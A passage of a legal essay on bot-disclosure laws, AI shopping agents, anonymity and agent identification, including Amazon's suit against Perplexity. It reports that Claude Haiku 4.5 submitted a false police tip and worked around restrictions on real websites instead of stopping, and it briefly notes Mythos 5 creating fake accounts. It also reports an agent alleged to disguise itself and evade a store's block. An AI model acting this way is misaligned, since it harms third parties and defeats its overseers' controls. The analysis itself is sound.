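Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, weaken the provider's duty in particular. Four of the six text models that Gausen and colleagues tested were open-weight. A user can retrain such a model to deny being an AI, or remove the filter that would have caught the denial. The AI Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't extend to Article 50, so a person who builds a chatbot on a downloaded model still has to comply, but no outside company filters what the chatbot tells the public.

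#### Journalists who did not exist

People can also use AI to deceive readers without running anything these laws would call a bot. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had shut down two foreign influence campaigns that used ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the Iranian campaign "Bogus Bylines". Its operators posed as seven Western journalists, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026) reports that they used ChatGPT to edit nearly 100 articles and pitch them to editors, and that real news outlets published the articles under the false names.

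California's 2018 law would not have required these operators to label anything, because people seem to have handled the journalists' correspondence themselves. Utah's and Maine's laws concern consumers, and Germany's concerns automated posts. The AI Act has a separate rule on AI-generated text about matters of public interest, but it exempts text that a human has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. An article that a newspaper's editor has approved fits that exemption well.

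Readers were wrong about who the authors were and whose interests they served, and a label saying "written with the help of AI" would not have corrected either mistake.

The Russian campaign relied even less on automation. Its operators set up a research centre in Latin America under an invented identity and hired local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Much of what the centre published was those employees' own research, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian operators seem to have used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). NPR also reports that OpenAI judged that efforts to place stories in established news outlets reached more people than fake social media accounts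 did. If that holds generally, bot laws regulate the method that reaches fewer people.

A legislature could catch the false journalists by requiring every author to publish under a true name, but that would also ban pseudonymous writing such as the Federalist Papers. Requiring disclosure when a foreign government directs or pays for an article would target the deception much more closely, though enforcement would still depend on finding operators in Tehran.

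### Attempts to override the state laws

The Trump administration has spent a year trying to limit state laws on AI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), in December 2025 the president ordered the attorney general to form a task force to challenge such laws in court. He also cut off some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous". In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement suggesting that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's AI Act.

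None of these is a statute, and an executive order can't repeal a state law, but pressure can still influence states. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department.

Congress could override state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have done so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their current bill, the narrower FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports. It would leave alone general laws, rules for deployers and users, and protections for minors. In November Trahan proposed going further by preserving any state law more protective than the federal one.

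On that wording, the laws in Utah and Maine look safe because they apply to the business that uses the chatbot. New York could rely on the exception for minors. A state that copied the EU and put the duty on developers would take more of a risk, since a court might treat a notice that a system is AI as transparency about risk.

### The designs side by side

The table compares these laws with California's 2018 law, which depends on the operator's intent. The laws that cover only trade do the least damage to anonymous speech, but they do nothing about bots in politics.

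| Law | What people learn, and when | Who must act | Easiest evasion | Lawful speech it catches | Effect on anonymity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2018 | That the account is a bot, if the operator discloses it to avoid liability for deception over a sale or vote | Person using the bot | Deny the intent, or write some posts by hand | Some campaign speech | Investigators must identify the operator to prove intent |
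| Utah, 2024, amended 2025 | That it is AI, when a customer clearly asks; at the start of high-risk professional services | Business or licensed professional | Rely on customers not asking | Very little | Slight, since businesses are usually known |
| Maine, 2025 | That it is not human, if a reasonable consumer could be misled | Anyone using the technology in trade | Argue that nobody would be fooled | Routine automated messages signed with a human name | Slight |
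| SB 243 and similar companion laws | That it is AI, at the start or repeatedly | Chatbot's operator | Fit the product into a business exception | Role-play that adults have chosen | None from the label, but some states require age estimates |
| New York, 2026 | Nothing new; chatbots may not pose as human to minors | Chatbot's operator | Minors use an adult's account | Historical and fictional characters, and opinions, for teenagers | Adults must pass an age check to get the full version |
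| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | That it is AI, by the first interaction, unless obvious | Provider | Claim that it is obvious, or alter an open-weight model | Art that depends on doubt about the speaker | Slight for companies, greater for hobbyists |
| German Interstate Media Treaty, 2020 | That a post is automated, on the post itself | Account holder and large social networks | Have a person press "send" | Handwritten posts sent on a schedule | Networks may ask suspected users for proof |
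| Bot Disclosure and Accountability Act (never enacted) | That a user runs an automated program | Social media companies, under federal rules | Add enough human work to look unautomated | Scheduling tools and harmless bots | Companies would have had to verify suspected accounts |

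## Agents that act for a person

Most bot disclosure laws make a business tell an individual that software is answering. With an AI agent, the individual is often the one using the software. A tenant might ask an agent to deal with the damp in her flat, for example, and in one afternoon it could buy a dehumidifier from a shop, warn other renters about the landlord on a local forum, and file a complaint with the city's housing office.

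The shop needs payment and a delivery address. The forum's readers want to know whether a real tenant has a damp flat, and the housing office needs the flat's address to inspect it. A label that reads "I am a bot" provides none of this information, and disclosing it could help the landlord work out who complained.

### What an agent can disclose

An agent can identify itself at three levels:

1. "I am automated."
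2. "I run on this company's system."
3. "I act for this person."

If the agent discloses only that it is automated, the forum can label its posts or limit how many it makes, and the tenant stays anonymous. But anyone who dislikes agents can then refuse to deal with hers.

Naming the company behind the system gives the other side someone to contact when an agent misbehaves. A website can also admit agents from companies it trusts and block the rest. The company's name doesn't identify the tenant, but the landlord's lawyer can use it to find out where to send a subpoena. The risk is greater if the agent carries a number unique to her account, because someone could then match her forum post to her housing complaint, which has her address on it.

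Naming the tenant gives the other side a person to bill, sue or write back to, but ends her anonymity. Often the other side could manage without her name. A shop that has been paid may not need to know who paid, and a forum could ask only for proof that a real person is behind the agent. Adler and colleagues propose personhood credentials partly to deal with agents that misrepresent whose goals they serve. A credential would show that a real person is behind the tenant's agent, but not that she is a tenant or that the agent is doing what she asked.

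### Agents as a disguise

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Private Again*, argue that agents could bring back a degree of anonymity that shoppers have not had since they paid in cash. Their example is someone buying a book on a stigmatised subject. In an ordinary online purchase, the search is tied to an account, the order to a billing address, the payment to a card and the parcel to a home. An agent could break all these links by shopping through an account it controls, paying with a single-use card number or cryptocurrency, and sending the book to a parcel locker. The shop would see an ordinary customer and have no way to connect the purchase with the reader or with anything else she had bought.

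Mukherjee and Chang think this would stop much of the discrimination online. Shops' software rarely needs data on a customer's race to discriminate, because it can set prices by postcode or choose recommendations from browsing habits that correlate with race. A shop with no information about the customer can't use these substitutes.

The same anonymity would make discrimination very hard to prove. A customer who says a shop treated her worse because of her race normally has to point to a similar customer of another race who was treated better, and the shop's records would no longer show anyone's race. If she argues that a neutral policy harms one group more than others, she needs statistics about each group, which nobody could compile. A federal court might also dismiss her lawsuit at the start, because the complaint must contain specific facts that make the accusation plausible, and plaintiffs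 often need the court's help to obtain such facts.

The two halves of this argument partly cancel out, since a perfect disguise would leave no discrimination to prove. The lost evidence matters when the disguise is imperfect. Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that payment data, a delivery address or a device's technical fingerprint could reveal the signals that the agent was meant to hide. The shop could then discriminate while its records showed only anonymous agents. Civil rights groups might still detect the discrimination by sending in pairs of agents that reveal different signals and comparing the prices, much as they send pairs of testers to landlords.

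Access to anonymity would also be unequal, because capable agents cost money and take skill to set up. Discrimination could then become concentrated on people without them. Mukherjee and Chang suggest free or subsidised agents, modelled on legal aid and public library internet access. They also point out that a programme reserving contracts for minority-owned businesses can't work if the bidders are anonymous agents.

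A money launderer would also want an agent that hides its user's identity. Mukherjee and Chang think that requiring identification in each transaction would defeat the purpose of such agents, so they suggest other safeguards. Companies that provide agents might keep records of whom each agent served and release them only when a judge authorises it. Insurance might compensate victims of fraud even if the culprit is never found, though Mukherjee and Chang don't work out who would pay for it.

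Shops could prevent all this by banning agents. Mukherjee and Chang expect many to try, because a shop earns only the margin on one sale from an anonymous customer. They compare a general demand for shoppers' identities with the pass laws that made free Black people carry papers before the Civil War. That comparison seems strained, because a customer whose agent is refused can still shop without one. Their more modest point, that banning agents lets shops discriminate again, is stronger.

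### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

A dispute over such a ban has reached a federal appeals court. In 2025 the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop on its user's instructions. The assistant works inside the user's Amazon account, so Amazon knows who the customer is, but Amazon objects to not being told when software is doing the shopping.

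An earlier Perplexity feature was closer to the design in *Private Again*. Kaba (2025) writes in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter written for Amazon, that in November 2024 Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts it managed itself. Perplexity agreed to stop after Amazon objected. One of Amazon's concerns was that people would struggle to return goods bought through someone else's account, a problem an anonymous shopper would also face.

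Kaba accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser. When Amazon blocked the assistant in August 2025, Kaba wrote, Perplexity released a version that got around the block within 24 hours. Kaba demanded in the letter that Perplexity identify its agents and respect Amazon's decisions about them. Perplexity replied that users have a right to choose their own agents (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). Amazon sued in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law, which prohibit unauthorised access to computers. In its complaint, Amazon described Perplexity's conduct as "trespass" carried out with code (Insurance Journal, 2025).

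Comet's "user-agent string", the line of text a browser sends to websites to name the software making a request, did not reveal that an agent was at work. Educated Guesswork, a technical blog, separates this complaint from two others in the lawsuit, that Comet is insecure and that its users miss out on Amazon's personalised shopping pages. An accurate string would fix neither of those. Browsers have copied one another's strings for decades so that websites will work properly, so a string that resembles Chrome's proves little by itself. The companies still dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string to escape the block.

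According to an article published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Kaba's letter left Comet free to enter the store if it identified itself. That interpretation seems too generous to Amazon, which had told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that the company's AI products could not use the store. The string would have let Amazon recognise the assistant and block it. Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025, so it had a commercial reason to exclude a rival's, in addition to its stated concern for customers.

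In March 2026 a trial judge, Maxine Chesney, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity after indicating that the question was close. The Ninth Circuit put her order on hold and then vacated it on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). Judge Milan Smith explained that the user's browser fetches Amazon's pages. Perplexity's assistant sends screenshots of them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact Amazon's servers. Smith therefore reasoned that the user "accesses" Amazon, with the assistant as a tool. He also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity.

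The court decided only that this hacking claim would probably fail on these facts, not that agents may conceal themselves. Smith noted that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

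Amazon has since relied more on contract. Its lawsuit against Perplexity continues, and on 21 September it filed an amended complaint accusing the company of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The evening before, Amazon had started blocking Muse, a new assistant from Meta. It cited security, privacy and transparency, according to *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026). Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see passwords.

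Shoppers who sent the agent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that unauthorised agents violate conditions "to which our customers have agreed". This puts the risk on the user, who could presumably lose their Amazon account. The First Amendment offers the user little protection against a private retailer.

### Identifiers that are hard to fake

A user-agent string is weak identification because any program can send any text. Signed web requests are meant to solve this. Under a proposed standard called Web Bot Auth, a company that runs agents creates a secret key and publishes a matching public one. Each request carries a signature made with the secret key, which covers the website's address and a time limit. The website checks the signature against the public key. An impostor can't make a valid signature without the secret key, and a signature copied from a request to another website won't pass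 the check.

This kind of signature identifies the system. All of a company's customers can share one key, so the tenant would be hidden among the agent's other users. Someone who runs an agent at home with a personal key gets much less protection, because the key links everything the agent signs, even though it doesn't contain a name.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes a more specific identifier, attached to a single instance of an AI system, such as one chat session. It could help an investigator find out whom to ask about an incident. An identifier that changes with every session reveals little about the tenant, but one that stays the same becomes a pseudonym that she did not choose and can't drop.

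*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes credentials showing that a particular user has authorised an agent and what the agent may do. A bank would want such a credential before letting software move money. The credential identifies the user, at least to the service that checks it, although a service could accept an account number instead of a legal name.

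None of these methods exposes an agent whose operator wants to hide it. If an agent omits the signature and imitates Chrome, a website can distinguish it from a person only by its behaviour. If websites respond by distrusting all unsigned traffic, they will also inconvenience people who browse by hand.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on several real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

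The tip was marked as spam. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (October 2026).

Tip lines usually let people stay anonymous because witnesses to a murder may fear the murderer. An automation label on the false tip would have given the police a reason to be careful with it. But the same label would appear on a true tip from a witness who had asked an agent to translate her words or disguise her writing style, and detectives might discard the tip.

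The name of the company would have been more useful, because the police could have contacted Anthropic at once instead of waiting for it to discover the tip. A genuine witness would lose little anonymity, because the company's other customers would have the same identifier. She would lose more if she feared the police themselves, since they would know which company might have her name.

Identifying the principal would have been the least useful of the three. The principal had not meant to send a tip, so a name would have led detectives to someone who knew nothing about a murder. Requiring names from real witnesses would defeat the purpose of the tip line.

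The case also supports having the company's servers sign requests instead of relying on the model to disclose what it is. A model that invents a tip, or creates fake accounts as Mythos 5 did, may well omit a label too. Servers can sign everything the agent sends, whether or not the model discloses itself, if the company has turned on signing for its tests as well as its products.

### A public number and a sealed name

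One compromise is to give each agent a public identifier and seal its principal's name until a court orders the name released. The audit trails that Mukherjee and Chang suggest would work roughly like this, as do vehicle licence plates. Anyone can read a plate and report a dangerous driver, but only the registration authority can match the number to an owner, and federal law restricts whom it may tell.

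The seal would be stronger than a license plate in one respect, because police can generally look up a vehicle's owner without a court order. But an agent's number could share some of the problems of plates. A plate number stays the same, so cameras can track a car around a city without anyone looking up the owner. The number identifies the owner, who may not be the driver, and criminals steal or copy plates. An agent's number could similarly lead to a stolen account, or to an employer whose worker gave the instructions.

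Cryptography can remove the tracking problem. In a group signature, which David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced in 1991, any member can sign for a group without revealing which member signed. A designated manager can later open a signature and identify the signer. Later designs divide that power, for example between a provider and a court, which would have to act together. Adler and colleagues deliberately rule out identifying the holder of a personhood credential, so a court could not obtain the holder's name from it.

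A law requiring providers to keep the name of an agent's user under seal would probably survive a First Amendment challenge when the agent is shopping, but political speech is different. Suppose the retired teacher has an agent email the town's residents about the mayor's road contracts. State law requires every message to carry the agent's number and requires the provider to keep the teacher's name under seal.

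A number is not a name, so *McIntyre* doesn't directly forbid it. But if all of McIntyre's leaflets, signed and unsigned, had carried the same number, anyone holding one of each could have worked out who wrote the unsigned ones. The number would have to change with each message to avoid this.

The state's best precedent is the Colorado badge case. The affidavits in that case, like a sealed record, did not reveal petition circulators' names to the people they spoke with. But Colorado had to verify signatures for a ballot measure, and the teacher is only giving an opinion.

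*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* is a serious obstacle to collecting names in advance. The state could reply that the provider, not the state, would hold the names. That makes leaks to officials less likely, but the state would still have forced people to give up their names before anyone suspected them of wrongdoing. Most customers of an AI company have already given it their payment details, so they might hardly notice the requirement. But someone who runs a downloaded model at home would have to register with an outsider before speaking, which is close to the permit requirement that the Court struck down in *Watchtower*.

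By analogy, Ohio could have asked McIntyre's printer who had paid for the leaflets, but that doesn't mean it could have made every printer keep a sealed list of the people who ordered political leaflets.

The value of the seal also depends on how easily a court will break it. If the mayor could get the teacher's name just by alleging libel in good faith, the seal would add almost no protection. The *Dendrite* test would protect the teacher better, but it might not stop a grand jury from getting the name or reassure people who distrust the government.

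A law requiring sealed registration for all agents would therefore probably be unconstitutional as applied to the teacher. A legislature could instead regulate only the release of names. It could let providers decide what records they need, but forbid them to identify a customer behind political speech unless a court had applied something like the *Dendrite* test. Nobody would have to register or add anything to a message. Some wrongdoers would be impossible to trace, as has always been true of some people who wrote unsigned leaflets.
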